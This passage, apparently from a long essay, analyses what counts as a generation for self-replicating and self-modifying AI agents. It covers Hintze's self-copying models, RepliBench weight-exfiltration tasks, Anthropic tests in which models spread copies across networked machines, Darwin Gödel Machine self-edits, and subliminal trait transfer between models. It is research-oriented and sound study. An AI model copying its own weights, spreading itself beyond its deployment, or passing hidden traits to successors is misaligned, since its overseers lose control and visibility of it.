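At all four mutation rates, the organisms that could still reproduce improved on the ancestor's 50%, but only to an average of 57 to 60%, and then they stalled. Meanwhile, the share of organisms with a working program fell, and faster at higher rates. At the highest rate, most populations died out. Biologists call this a mutational meltdown, in which harmful mutations build up faster than selection can remove them. The program took up 1,430 of the text's 2,030 bytes, so a mutation that changed the text was more likely to damage the program than to improve the controller.

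Twelve populations at the highest rate stopped mutating. In each, a mutation had independently led the organisms to write two stray characters in the line of the program that altered the weights. The characters turned the rest of that line into a comment, which a computer ignores, so every child from then on was an exact copy. The exact copiers took over because none of their children carried a fatal mutation. Since only about a third of ordinary copies at this rate were free of changes, the advantage could be large. At the lowest rate, 97% of copies were exact anyway, so an organism had little to gain by switching mutation off. This may be why Hintze reports populations that stopped mutating only at the highest rate.

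Natural selection can produce exact copying. Hintze expects the same pressure on other replicators. Most mutations that have any effect are harmful, so selection tends to lower mutation rates. In living things, chance and the resources that accurate copying requires keep the rate above zero, but a language model can be copied with no mutations.

Hintze then tried to prevent freezing by giving a fitness of zero to any child identical to its parent. All 80 populations under this rule died out, either through meltdown or because too few children differed from their parents. This weakens the case for counting only changed copies as offspring. Hintze's own count of generations also includes exact copies, because a population counted as frozen when no child had differed from its parent for 20 generations. If a generation required a mutation, none would have passed in that time.

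The experiment's relevance to large models is less clear. Hintze concludes that a lineage of self-copying models is unlikely to evolve in this way, but tested only a narrow range of designs and leaves open whether a better one would succeed. Much of the trouble arose because one random process altered both the copying program and the skill under selection. An agent that copies its weights with its computer's ordinary file-copying program doesn't have that problem, because a change to the weights leaves the program intact. But such an agent also makes exact copies from the start, as the twelve frozen populations did by the end.

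### Have models copied their own weights?

In an early report of self-replication, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) reported that agents built on two freely downloadable models, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B, could replicate themselves and produce a chain of replicas.

In 2025, Black, Stickland and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute released RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks that breaks replication into four parts: obtaining resources, getting the weights out, installing a copy on another computer, and keeping it running there. They tested five leading models and judged that none posed a credible threat of self-replication at the time, although the models succeeded at many of the component tasks and were improving quickly. In evolutionary terms, installing a working copy is the step that makes a new individual.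 Resources and the ability to keep running affect how many descendants it has.

By late 2026, GLM-5.2 (a freely downloadable Chinese model) and stronger models could replicate from start to finish in simplified tests at the AI company Anthropic, according to *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026). Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could manage many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. At their past rate of improvement, these small models would match GLM-5.2 by the end of the year. Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator built on small models to take days to double its numbers.

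In one test, GLM-5.2 reached all eight machines on a simulated network in four out of five trials (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). The number of generations in those trials could range from one, if the first agent made all seven copies itself, to seven, if each new agent made the next.

Nolan quotes Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, who objects that in the experiments the researchers' own software launched the agents, the agents had instructions to spread, and the target machines required no login. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) also notes that Anthropic had removed some security steps. These are good reasons for caution about how models would fare on real networks. They matter less for whether the copying was reproduction, because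 viruses and apple trees also need a good deal of outside help to reproduce.

Another objection concerns parentage. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) reports that, according to critics, the controlling model ran elsewhere during the experiments. If so, the controlling model was like the apple grower, and the new file's parent is the file it was copied from.

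The same point applies to a distinction Zhou and Freeman make in passing, between a self-spreading agent that carries its weights with it and one that downloads them again from a public website each time. Either way, a new agent starts running on the same model. But the new agent inherits changes to its parent's weights only if the parent passes on its own weight file. After ten rounds of downloading, there have been ten generations of agents, but every weight file was copied directly from the public original.

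Some agents in these tests inherited notes as well as weights. Nolan reports that when small models left notes for later copies of themselves, their success at one setup task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones.

### Is a second instance a birth?

Most instances of a model, meaning separate running processes, start because a company has more customers to serve and runs another instance from the same weight file. Should the new instance count as a birth, or only as growth of the original?

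If both instances use one stored file, there is no new individual at the level of weights, just as a document open in two windows is still one document. Two agents that share the file may still be separate individuals if each has its own memory and instructions, as in the earlier example of ten generations of agents on an unchanged model.

The harder case is a company that copies the file to a second machine. There are now two files, and by Godfrey-Smith's reasoning about exact duplicates, it doesn't matter that they are identical. But a human body also makes new cells constantly, and we call that growth. *Some theoretical insights into the hologenome theory of evolution* argues that a body can reproduce as a whole, while the people of a city can't, because the body's cells have lost the ability to live and reproduce on their own over their history. *Two kinds of evolutionary individuals*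 makes a related distinction between systems whose parts can withdraw, at least at some stages, and systems whose parts can't.

A model copy's ability to withdraw depends partly on whether it can fail alone. The company's second machine can break down while the first keeps running, so the two are separate in that respect. It also depends on who pays for new copies. If both copies' earnings go into one account, and that account pays for the next copy, we can't tell which of them has had the offspring. The Price equation needs a fitness value, w, for each individual, and here only the account has one.

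A company would normally install each new instance from a master file, not from whichever instance had performed best. A thousand instances installed this way are siblings, all one step from the master, so they make up one generation even if each counts as a birth. Selection can't act on the differences between them, because an instance that does its work well leaves no more copies than one that does it badly.

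Nolan describes an Anthropic test in which researchers split a version of Gemma 4, a small Google model, across 15 Android TV boxes because no single box had enough memory to hold it. Each box ran one piece, and no piece could work or copy the model by itself. The 15 boxes therefore held one individual, while the eight machines in the simulated network could hold eight.

| Arrangement | Weight files | Can one fail alone? | Can one leave copies of its own? | Count at the level of weights |
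| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two instances using one stored file | 1 | Not if the file is lost | No | One individual |
| One model split across 15 boxes | 1, in pieces | No | No | One individual |
| A company's second machine, set up from a master file | 2 or more | Yes | No | Growth |
| A copy on a separately run machine with its own budget | 2 | Yes | Yes | Birth |

An arrangement can move from one row to another without any further copying. A young strawberry plant stays attached to its parent by a runner until the runner withers or someone cuts it. Similarly, a company might sell its second machine, with the weights still on it, to a buyer who then runs and copies those weights independently. The sale changes no file and starts no new instance, but from then on the two copies can have different numbers of descendants.

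## Does an edit to prompts, memory or scaffold count?

Most changes an agent makes to itself are edits to text, such as adding a note to its memory, rewording an instruction or repairing a tool. These edits leave its weights unchanged. Whether a generation passes depends on what else happens. Here are three ways the instruction "check every calculation twice" could enter an agent's files.

| What happens | Agents afterwards | Agents with the instruction | Generations |
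| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A running agent adds it and makes no copy | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A running agent adds it and then copies itself | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| An agent copies itself and adds it only to the copy | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The edit is a mutation each time, because any copy of the edited files will inherit it. The generation comes from the copying.

Timing affects how far a mutation spreads, but not how many generations pass. If every agent copies itself once a day, one agent becomes eight after three days. If the first agent adds an instruction before its first copy, all eight will have it. If one of the two agents present after the first day adds it, four will have it, and if one of the final eight adds it, only that agent will. The lineage has been through three rounds of copying in every case.

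Engineers need similar distinctions, because anyone who moves a long-lived agent between machines must know which copy may continue its work. Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, use "evolve" for a change to an agent's code and "identity update" for a change to its identity record. Both give the agent a new version number. "Replicate" means running the same saved state in two places at once, and "descend" or "fork" means setting up an independent agent with its own private state. Only these last operations add an agent, so "evolve" here means a mutation within one individual.

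### What the offspring inherits

*Personality Self-Replicators* gives a harmless example of an agent reproducing. Alice creates an OpenClaw agent called BobClaw and tells it to copy itself. BobClaw downloads the public scaffold onto a second machine, copies its personality files across and starts the new agent. The two agents now have the same personality, although BobClaw did not pass on a model or most of the program that runs it.

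The post concludes that the identity files are what evolves. Files that make an agent better at spreading will become more common. The model limits this process, since editing a text file can't give an agent abilities that its model lacks. The post compares such agents to computer viruses, which also need a host system. The comparison also works for biological viruses, since nobody counts a host cell's divisions as generations of the virus.

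On this view, an edit is a heritable mutation only if the copying process carries over the edited file. The new agent started from the public version of OpenClaw, so it would not have inherited a repair that BobClaw had made to its own installation, just as a child does not inherit a mutation in a parent's skin. It would have inherited the repair if BobClaw had copied the whole installation.

Calling the model a "host" may understate its role. It reads the files and produces all the agent's behaviour, so one could argue that it is more like a bird's brain than like the island the bird lives on. One way to test this is to change the model and see what happens to the lineage.

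### Changing the model

An agent's files can survive a change of model. Zhao and Zhao moved an established agent from a GPT-5.6 model running in OpenAI's Codex to Claude Opus 5 running in Anthropic's Claude Code. Its identity, memory, code version and 22 old task numbers were the same afterwards. They point out that this doesn't show the agent behaved the same way.

The best comparison for behaviour comes from *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026). Wilson, Dang and colleagues ran thirteen OpenClaw agents for a week on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. One agent had the default settings. The other twelve formed three groups of four, and the agents within each group differed in only one part of their configuration.

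| What differed within the group | Shortest average post or comment | Longest average post or comment | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Persona file | 9 words | 261 words | 28 |
| Model | 96 words | 216 words | 2.3 |
| Operating instructions and memory settings | 66 words | 93 words | 1.4 |

The persona file had by far the largest effect, but the model also mattered. With identical files, an agent on Claude Opus 4.7 wrote more than twice as much per post or comment as one on GPT-5.4. Each setting had only one agent, and all the agents in the model group used the default persona file, so the study doesn't show how well a distinctive persona persists after a change of model.

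*Stable Personas* (2026) comes closer to answering that, with an experiment in which several models took on the same set of personas. The assigned persona accounted for about 90% of the variation in personality scores, while the choice of model accounted for 0.3% when the models rated themselves and 2.6% when observers rated them. These shares depend on which personas and models the experimenters chose, because very different personas account for more of the variation than similar ones. Still, the results suggest that a persona written in text can carry over to another model.

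Other traits may come mostly from the model. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) compares characters that differed only in their persona text. When a user asked for help giving honest feedback on a friend's weak novel, two of them sounded quite different but gave much the same advice. A lineage that changes models might therefore keep its voice but give different advice.

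I think "environment" is a reasonable description of a rented model, though an environment can have large effects. If a company replaces its model, every agent that rents it may behave differently, as plants would in new soil. But the generation count stays the same, because no new agent has been created and each existing one still has the files it inherited.

An agent can inherit its parent's choice of model without any weights being copied. In OpenClaw, that choice is an entry in a configuration file, so offspring will run on the same model as their parent if copying carries the entry over. In a population split between two models, selection could then favour agents with one entry over agents with the other. If every agent uses the same model, the choice of model can't explain why some leave more offspring than others.

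### Prompts that evolve in a market

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, tested whether inherited text alone is enough for evolution. Each population had 20 agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, that differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a task. In each of 25 rounds, the agents had to solve an arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers.

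Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for submitting any answer. When an agent's balance fell below zero, it went bankrupt and the experimenters' program removed it. To replace it, the program picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random, had the model rewrite that agent's prompt "with variation", and started a new agent with the result. Every replacement was therefore a birth, because the edited prompt went to a new agent while the parent kept running with its old one.

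The experiment had three conditions:

- In the accuracy condition, a wrong answer cost 500 units.
- In the token condition, wrong answers cost nothing, but each token (a word or part of a word) that an agent wrote cost one unit.
- In the neutral condition, there was no money. The program removed two agents at random each round and chose their replacements' parents at random.

The agents had no memory, got no feedback and never learned the payment rules, so they couldn't adapt by working out what paid. Pilgrim and colleagues ran each condition ten times and followed the descendants of each of the 20 founding agents. The table gives averages over the ten runs.

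| | Accuracy | Token | Neutral |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers, first and last round | 37% → 94% | 37% → 10% | 38% → 67% |
| Tokens per answer, first and last round | 312 → 443 | 309 → 160 | 310 → 383 |
| Replacements per round | 0.74 | 1.99 | 2 |
| Founding lineages left at the end | 5.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |
| Leading lineage's share at the end | 47% | 93% | 32% |

Accuracy fell sharply in the token condition, although the market didn't reward wrong answers. Agents that write less also work through fewer steps, and the two traits changed together in all three conditions. By the end, one prompt in the token condition began "You are a silent calculator", while one in the accuracy condition included an instruction to double-check calculations.

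In the neutral condition, which had no selection, lineages grew or died out by drift, meaning random change in the make-up of a population. Each of the 20 founders began with a 5% share. About 13 of their lineages died out, and the largest of the rest grew to 32%. So one lineage making up a third of a small population of agents is poor evidence that its members are better at anything.

The token condition's 93% is much harder to attribute to chance, since its agents were replaced at almost the same rate as those in the neutral condition. In eight of its ten runs, the whole final population descended from one founder, which never happened in the neutral condition. The accuracy condition's 47% is closer to the neutral condition's 32%, but chance alone would probably have produced less than 32% there, because it had only about a third as many replacements and so less opportunity for drift.

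The neutral condition also checked the effect of mutation without selection. The share of correct answers rose from 38% to 67%. This rise wasn't statistically significant over ten runs, but Pilgrim and colleagues can't rule out that the model tends to rewrite prompts in ways that call for more careful work. In the Price equation, such a tendency would belong to the transmission term. Pilgrim and colleagues credit selection for the changes in accuracy in both markets and for the fall in token use in the token condition, but not for the rise in token use in the accuracy condition.

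The experiment's 25 rounds amounted to fewer than 25 generations. In the neutral condition, two of the 20 agents were new each round, and each was one copying further from a founder than its parent, so the average distance from a founder grew by 2/20, or 0.1, per round and reached about 2.5 by the end. In the accuracy condition, a typical run had only 18 or 19 births in total.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

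An agent's scaffold can evolve in the same way as its prompt. The best-known example comes from Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change is an improvement. The Darwin version tests its changes instead. It starts with an archive that contains one coding agent and repeats the following cycle:

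1. It draws a parent from the archive. Agents with high scores are more likely to be chosen, and those that already have many children are less likely, but every agent has some chance.
2. A reasoning model usually reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes an improvement.
3. The parent writes the improvement into its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts ten coding tasks, and more if it does well.
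5. If the child can still edit code, it joins the archive. The parent stays there too, unchanged, and can be chosen again.

The weights never change, but after 80 cycles the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks on SWE-bench, which tests fixing faults in real software, compared with 20.0% for the original agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

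The improvements also held when the model changed. On Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original scaffold scored 19.0% on SWE-bench and the evolved one 59.5%. On o3-mini, the scores were 23.0% and 33.0%. The gain was about four times as large on Claude 3.7 Sonnet as on o3-mini. Similarly, the same gene variant can have a large effect in one environment and a small effect in another.

The paper calls step 3 self-modification because an agent edits its own code. But the archive then contains both the old agent and the new one, so the step is copying with modification, like the last row of the table of edits. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents. Overwriting the parents would have lost the better version each time, but the archive kept them available in case the new branches did not improve.

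A cycle is not always a generation either. Rong He (2026), in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, reanalysed the project's public logs and found that 49% of attempts on SWE-bench produced a working agent. Eighty cycles therefore produced about 39 children. Some of them shared a parent, so the longest line of descent had fewer generations than that.

The logs also show that these edits resembled mutations. If agents learned from a failure, their edits should have fixed the task that prompted them more often than the parent's other failed tasks. Of 145 edits, 12 fixed their target, while about 16 would be expected to if the target made no difference. A typical edit on SWE-bench fixed about seven tasks out of 58 and broke about six. In simulations where the average edit had no effect on the score, selection alone took the best agent to a median of 51%, almost exactly the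 real system's score. Selection among undirected edits is therefore enough to explain the gains, though other explanations remain possible.

Edits can be better aimed than this. In a separate experiment, Rong He showed a small model a question it had got wrong, along with the correct answer, and had it revise its own instructions. The revisions fixed that question 52% of the time and the model's other failures only 27% of the time. How well an edit is aimed doesn't affect the generation count, because a well-aimed edit is still a mutation and still needs a copying event to reach a new agent.

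The archive records each agent's parent, so it can also be used to measure heredity directly. Rong He plotted children's SWE-bench scores against their parents' and found a slope of 0.65, which means children inherited about two-thirds of their parents' advantage.

### The successors

Later systems keep the archive but change how they choose parents or make edits. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes two of them. The earlier one, the Huxley–Gödel Machine, evaluates a possible parent by its whole branch of the family tree. Suppose an agent has passed 5 of its 10 tests and its descendants have passed 30 of 40. The agent's own record gives an estimated success rate of (5 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 50%, while its branch gives (35 + 1)/(50 + 2), or 69%. The machine uses the branch's record to select the next parent, which it can only do if the tree correctly separates children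 from later versions of the same agent.

The Mendel Gödel Machine adds cross-lineage hybridization, in which the editor compares an agent's failed attempt at a task with the attempt of an agent from another lineage, then edits the first agent to produce a child. The child receives no code from the second agent, so I would count the first as its only parent and the second as a source of advice. On a 60-task version of Polyglot, this system raised a Qwen model's score from 50.8% to 93.2%, compared with 77.9% for the Huxley–Gödel Machine. A scaffold it evolved on SWE-bench with the same Qwen model also raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score from 45.0% to 75.0%.

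In the original Darwin Gödel Machine, the procedure that proposed edits was fixed. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) made that procedure part of the agent's editable code, so that children could inherit changes in how they edit. Its agents improved from 0% to 71% at predicting whether a conference had accepted a paper, although part of the gain came from learning to answer in the required format. Evolved agents were also much better than the original agent at producing improved versions for a new task, grading answers to mathematics problems.

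The original system already had some inheritance of this kind. According to Rong He, when SWE-bench agents edited themselves, the share of attempts that produced a working child rose from 43% in the first half of the run to 55% in the second. When the original agent did all the editing, the share fell from 42% to 23%. Hintze's self-copying models also inherited their way of reproducing, but it mostly decayed.

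The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) groups Live-SWE-agent with the Darwin and Huxley–Gödel machines and describes all three as evolving. Live-SWE-agent changes its own tools while it works on a task, but these edits don't produce a second agent, so they count as mutations rather than generations.

### Very small and very large edits

Some edits have no visible effect. In one of Rong He's experiments, an agent's instructions included a faulty rule about navigation questions, which the agent ignored. Of 28 revised copies made after the editor had seen a failed question, 27 still contained the rule. The rule resembled a silent mutation in DNA, which offspring inherit even though it has no effect on them. Biologists use silent mutations to work out which organisms are related, and an ignored line of text could help show which agents are related. It would be odd to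 count the line's first appearance as the start of a new generation.

It is also hard to be sure that an edit has no effect. When Rong He changed only the blank spaces in a set of instructions, one model's score on 240 questions changed by −0.4 to +1.7 percentage points, and another's by −1.7 to +4.2. An edit might also affect one model but not another. If an edit had to change behaviour to count as a generation, the count for the same files would therefore depend on the model and the test.

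Very large edits raise the opposite problem, that offspring may no longer resemble their parents. One parent in these experiments had sound instructions and answered 79% of questions correctly. Its children, whose instructions an editor revised after seeing one failed question, scored 19 points lower on average. Children that kept the parent's line about answer length and format lost 5 points, and those with a rewritten line lost 26, though their instructions may have been worse in other ways too.

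A heavily edited copy still counts as a new generation if someone built it from its parent's files, but it may not inherit the parent's advantages. If most edits in a population were this drastic, the slope of offspring traits against parent traits would approach zero, and selection would have little lasting effect. There is no sharp line between a heavy edit and the extreme case, in which new text replaces every identity file and the new agent has no parent, just as if its owner had written it from scratch.

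Text seems to tolerate large edits better than code does. *Personality Self-Replicators* argues that agents defined by text can mutate quite freely and still work. In one set of Rong He's tests, 472 of 480 edits to written instructions left a working agent. On SWE-bench, about half of the Darwin Gödel Machine's code edits did. The machine discards the failures, so its archive lists only the new agents that could continue the lineage.

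Identity files can also merge. An agent might take its persona from one agent and its memory from another, which would give it two parents. If one parent was three generations from the founder of the lineage and the other was seven, the child is four generations away along one line and eight along the other.

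## Does a training run count?

A training run changes the model's weights, unlike the edits in the last section. A computer runs the model on some examples, measures how far its output is from what the trainer wants, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times. Any later copy of the weight file inherits the changes, so a training run is a source of mutations. Whether it also counts as a generation depends on what the run starts from and what remains when it ends.

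| What happens | Weight files afterwards | What the trained model takes from the agent's model | Generations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An agent fine-tunes its only weight file and overwrites it | 1 | Everything, since it is the same individual | 0 |
| An agent copies its weight file and fine-tunes the copy | 2 | Its starting weights | 1 |
| An agent trains a new model from random weights on text that its own model wrote | 2 | Only what the text conveys | 1 |

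Thursday's run, in the week described at the start, added no generation because it only changed an existing agent. If the first agent had instead left the second alone and started a third from a newly trained copy, that would have added a generation. Copying a file and then fine-tuning the copy counts as one generation, not two, because it adds only one model.

All three kinds of training run can add heritable differences, but an overwrite leaves no old version to compete with the new one. In the other two cases, parent and child both exist and can leave different numbers of descendants, so selection can act on the differences between them.

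### Step, checkpoint or run

Someone might prefer to count a smaller unit than the whole run. The smallest is a gradient step, which is one adjustment of the weights. In the simplest method,

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η∇L(wₜ).

Here wₜ is the list of weights before the step. L is the loss, a measure of the model's error on the current examples, and ∇L shows how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly. The learning rate, η, sets the size of the adjustment. A checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved partway through a run, is an intermediate unit. The three questions from earlier have different answers for each unit.

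| Unit | Does it make a new individual? | Does it add or pass on heritable differences? | Can selection act on the result? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient step | No, the new weights replace the old | Usually adds a small one | No, since only one version exists |
| Saved checkpoint | Only if someone runs it or trains from it separately | Passes on all changes up to that point | Yes, if several checkpoints compete |
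| Whole run | Yes, if it starts from a new copy or from random weights | Adds many at once | Yes, if the resulting models compete |

The number of steps also depends on settings that have little to do with evolution. Ten steps on one example each, at a tenth of the learning rate, change the weights in almost the same way as one step that averages over all ten examples. Counting each step as a generation would therefore give ten times as many generations for nearly the same model.

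Counting runs can also give the wrong number of generations. If a computer crashes and the owner resumes training from the last checkpoint, there may be two runs in the log, but there is still one model, and the checkpoint served as a backup. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, compares stored earlier versions of a model to a seed bank, which lets a population draw on its own past. If someone starts a separate line from a checkpoint while the original model continues, the new generation begins when that line starts, not when the checkpoint was saved.

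An experiment with both gradient steps and births shows how far the counts can diverge. In *PopuLoRA*, Creus Castanyer, Bradway and colleagues (2026) trained a population of four "teachers", which set programming problems, and four "students", which tried to solve them. All eight shared one frozen model, and each had its own adapter, a small set of extra weights that take little compute to train. Training lasted 200 steps. Every ten steps, the program replaced the weakest teacher and the weakest student with new ones, each built from the adapters of one or two highly rated parents.

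That gives about 20 rounds of replacement and 40 births. Each round replaces a quarter of the population, so the average adapter moves about a quarter of a generation further from the founders per round and ends about five generations away. The experiment could be reported as 200, 20 or 5 "generations", but only the last figure measures descent.

### Models rebuilt from a text

The clearest case of training an offspring from scratch comes from Hintze's experiments, which passed on a short text instead of weights. The 1,791-byte text, which Hintze calls the genome, is a program that builds a small language model with random weights and trains it to recite the text itself. When prompted with "Let there be life!", the trained model writes out the text, and the computer runs that output to build the next model. The mathematician John von Neumann had proposed the same scheme for self-reproducing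 machines, in which a machine both follows and copies a description of itself.

The model writes one byte at a time, sampling each from the probabilities it has learned, and occasionally writes the wrong byte. These sampling errors are the mutations, and the next model inherits them because it learns from the altered text.

Hintze describes training as development, like the growth of an embryo. The weights are the body, and the child never receives them. One generation therefore runs from one trained model to the next. It includes up to 5,000 gradient steps, which are like the embryo's cell divisions and don't count as separate generations.

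To check that mutations were inherited, Hintze had three successive models write 20 offspring texts each. The models produced 14, 15 and 14 exact copies, and every error in the other texts was fatal. In one, the program saved the new model under a misspelled name, so the computer couldn't find it. Hintze then added 1,027 bytes of comments, where an error can't break the program. In one working mutant, the word "ever" in a comment had become "evs.". All 20 of its offspring carried the misspelling, as did all 20 offspring of one of them.

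Selection needed a worse copier to work on. Hintze designed one whose text contained 48 short lines that set the model's size, learning rate and other features. Only about 5.5% of its offspring were exact copies. Each of the 100 organisms in the population had a budget of 40 trillion calculations. Its own training used some of the budget, and each offspring cost one trillion, so cheaper training left room for more offspring. Two mutations made most of the difference:

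| Organism | Cost of its own training (trillions of calculations) | Offspring | Exact copies among them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ancestor | 15.6 | 24 | 2 |
| Mutant with a slightly wider model | 18.5 | 21 | 12 |
| Its descendant, which also learned faster | 14.5 | 25 | 21 |

The number of offspring barely changed, but the number of exact copies rose tenfold. In 16 generations, the average share of exact copies rose from 5.5% to 92%. All 88 organisms that could still reproduce at the end had inherited both mutations.

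In an earlier run, Hintze had favoured organisms that used little compute for training, whether or not their offspring worked. A mutant with broken settings used very little because it hardly trained its model at all, and in generation 17 it filled 99 of the 100 places for parents. Its offspring couldn't reproduce, and the population died out in generation 18. Counting every new text as a birth would have shown plenty of births just before the extinction. But the process lacked recurrence in Godfrey-Smith's sense, because the mutant's offspring never returned to the original form.

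### Evolving a skill through training

Copying was the only skill under selection in that population. Hintze also followed single lineages whose genomes carried extra information. In one, this was a 64-letter table of moves for the block-catching game described earlier. During training, the program varied these letters by design, so a typical child differed from its parent in about four of them and copied the rest accurately.

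At each step, 20 offspring played the game, and the best one that could build a working model and reproduce replaced the old parent. The score rose from 47.5% to 80% in eight steps. It reached 90% at step 41 and 100% at step 107, after 75 minutes on one graphics processor. Each step was a full generation with its own training run. The populations that mutated their weights directly had stalled on this game. Hintze attributes the difference to the deliberate variation, which affected only the moves.

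Anything not under selection tended to decay. Another lineage carried 100 questions with their answers, such as the capital of France, but these had no effect on how many offspring it left. After 300 steps, 26 of the question-and-answer lines had mutated, and the model could answer 84 of the questions.

### Teaching a child what the parent knows

A short genome can't hold everything a large model has learned. Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest models in its family, was trained on about 36 trillion tokens of text. Hintze tried to pass on some of that knowledge by teaching. The parent generated a large body of text, and the child, a new network with random weights, learned to match the parent's probabilities for each next token. At intervals, the child also trained to reproduce the genome, which contained the instructions for repeating the process.

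Once a child had trained on about a billion tokens, most of the genomes it wrote worked, and many were exact copies. One child's genome was then used to train a grandchild.

The knowledge did not come through nearly as well. Hintze measured it as

recovery = (child's score − chance) / (parent's score − chance).

If guessing scores 25%, the parent scores 65% and the child scores 38%, the child recovers 13 of the parent's 40 points above chance, or about a third. A child trained on 2 billion tokens averaged roughly that recovery over seven tests. More text might not close the gap. The best-fitting curve levels off at a recovery of 0.41, although a straight line fits about as well.

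Such a child takes about two days to make on an H200, a data-centre processor, or three days on a high-end consumer graphics card. Renting the H200 for two days costs $100 to $200. Hintze estimates that training 100 children on 10 billion tokens each would take one such graphics card four and a half years.

This is one generation with two channels of inheritance, the genome and knowledge, and the genome is passed on far more accurately. Selection could act on differences in the genome with little loss. It is unknown whether selection could act on differences in knowledge, because all the children had the same parent. To measure the heritability of knowledge, Hintze would have to use several parents and check whether the children of better-informed parents knew more.

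### How much comes from the previous model?

Over many generations of teaching, models lose rare knowledge first. Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, trained a simple word-prediction model on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, then trained each later model on text from the one before. Some lineages also received fresh passages from the book in every generation. The table shows how many of the original rare words remained in the training text after twelve generations, minus the number that the fresh passages alone would have supplied.

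| Share of fresh text | Rare words remaining | Supplied by fresh text | Found only in the previous model's text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| 10% | 49% | 15% | 34% |
| 30% | 75% | 40% | 35% |
| 50% | 86% | 60% | 26% |

With 10% fresh text, about two-thirds of the surviving rare words (34 out of 49) came only through the previous model. With 50%, less than a third did. The previous model is still a parent in these experiments, since the experimenter deliberately trained each model on the previous one's output. But the link is too weak to count if a company trains a model on web pages that happen to include text from a hundred older models. None of them is a main cause of the new model, so it has no definite parent among them.

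A lineage can also pass on text but not weights. Le ran ten generations with OPT-125m, a small pretrained model, starting each generation from the model's original weights. With no fresh text, the lineage kept 59% of its rare words, whereas random loss alone would have left 33%. Le suggests that the pretrained weights kept reintroducing words that had dropped out of the text. Each model's weights were only one generation from the original, even though the text in the last training set had passed through ten generations.

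When each model instead inherited its predecessor's trained weights, the lineage kept more facts in an unchanging world but gave more outdated answers when the facts changed.

### Traits that readers can't see in the training text

A child can also inherit traits that nobody would notice in the text it learns from. Cloud and colleagues (2025) called this subliminal learning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. The experimenter tells a model (the teacher) that it loves owls and asks it to continue lists of numbers. A filter removes any answer that contains anything but numbers. A fresh copy of the same model (the student) then trains on the remaining answers, and afterwards it often names the owl as its favourite animal.

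Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that it depends on a particular method of training adapters. They found it only at certain adapter sizes, and not when they trained all the model's weights. Feng and colleagues repeated the test with a suitable learning rate for each size and found that the smallest adapters transferred the trait most strongly. After training on the same 25,800 lists from a teacher with a preference for cats, a student with the smallest adapter named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained. Larger sets of lists also transferred the preference more strongly.

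Adapters aren't essential, though. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, produced the effect in Pythia-160M, a small model, while training all its weights. They also tested how closely teacher and student have to be related. They counted a student as a success if its preference for the teacher's animal was stronger than that of any student in a control group.

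| Teacher and student | Runs that succeeded | Typical rise in the preference, among successes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, training data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

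Preferences passed only weakly between unrelated models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) similarly reports that signals of a trait carried over between two variants of OLMo 3, one built for chat and one for longer reasoning, but not between models from different families.

In the same-model tests, teacher and student are both modified versions of one base model, so at the level of weights they are siblings. The student learns the teacher's preference from the numbers. A family tree drawn only from weight files would not show this transfer.

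The teacher's stage of training matters too. Tang and colleagues tested checkpoints of the same model and found that some were good at passing on a preference but poor at acquiring one, while others were the reverse. A student also does not always acquire exactly the teacher's trait. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) compared preferences for 30 colours and found that students often developed related preferences as well.

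An inherited trait may show up only under certain conditions. Nief and colleagues trained a student model on numbers from a teacher model that had a preference for wolves. The student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when given the same system prompt as in training, but in only 13% when the prompt was empty, not far above the untrained model's 9%. Someone who tested it only with the empty prompt would have concluded that it had inherited almost nothing.

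### Reshaping an existing model

An experiment posted in April 2026 tried to pass on a whole persona. People in online communities had shared a prompt that made GPT-4o present itself as an "awakened" being. The experimenters fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4o until it took on this persona readily. They then asked it what a successor should preserve, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a helper, and used the answers to produce 50 training conversations. They fine-tuned two models on these conversations: an ordinary GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, which has a different design.

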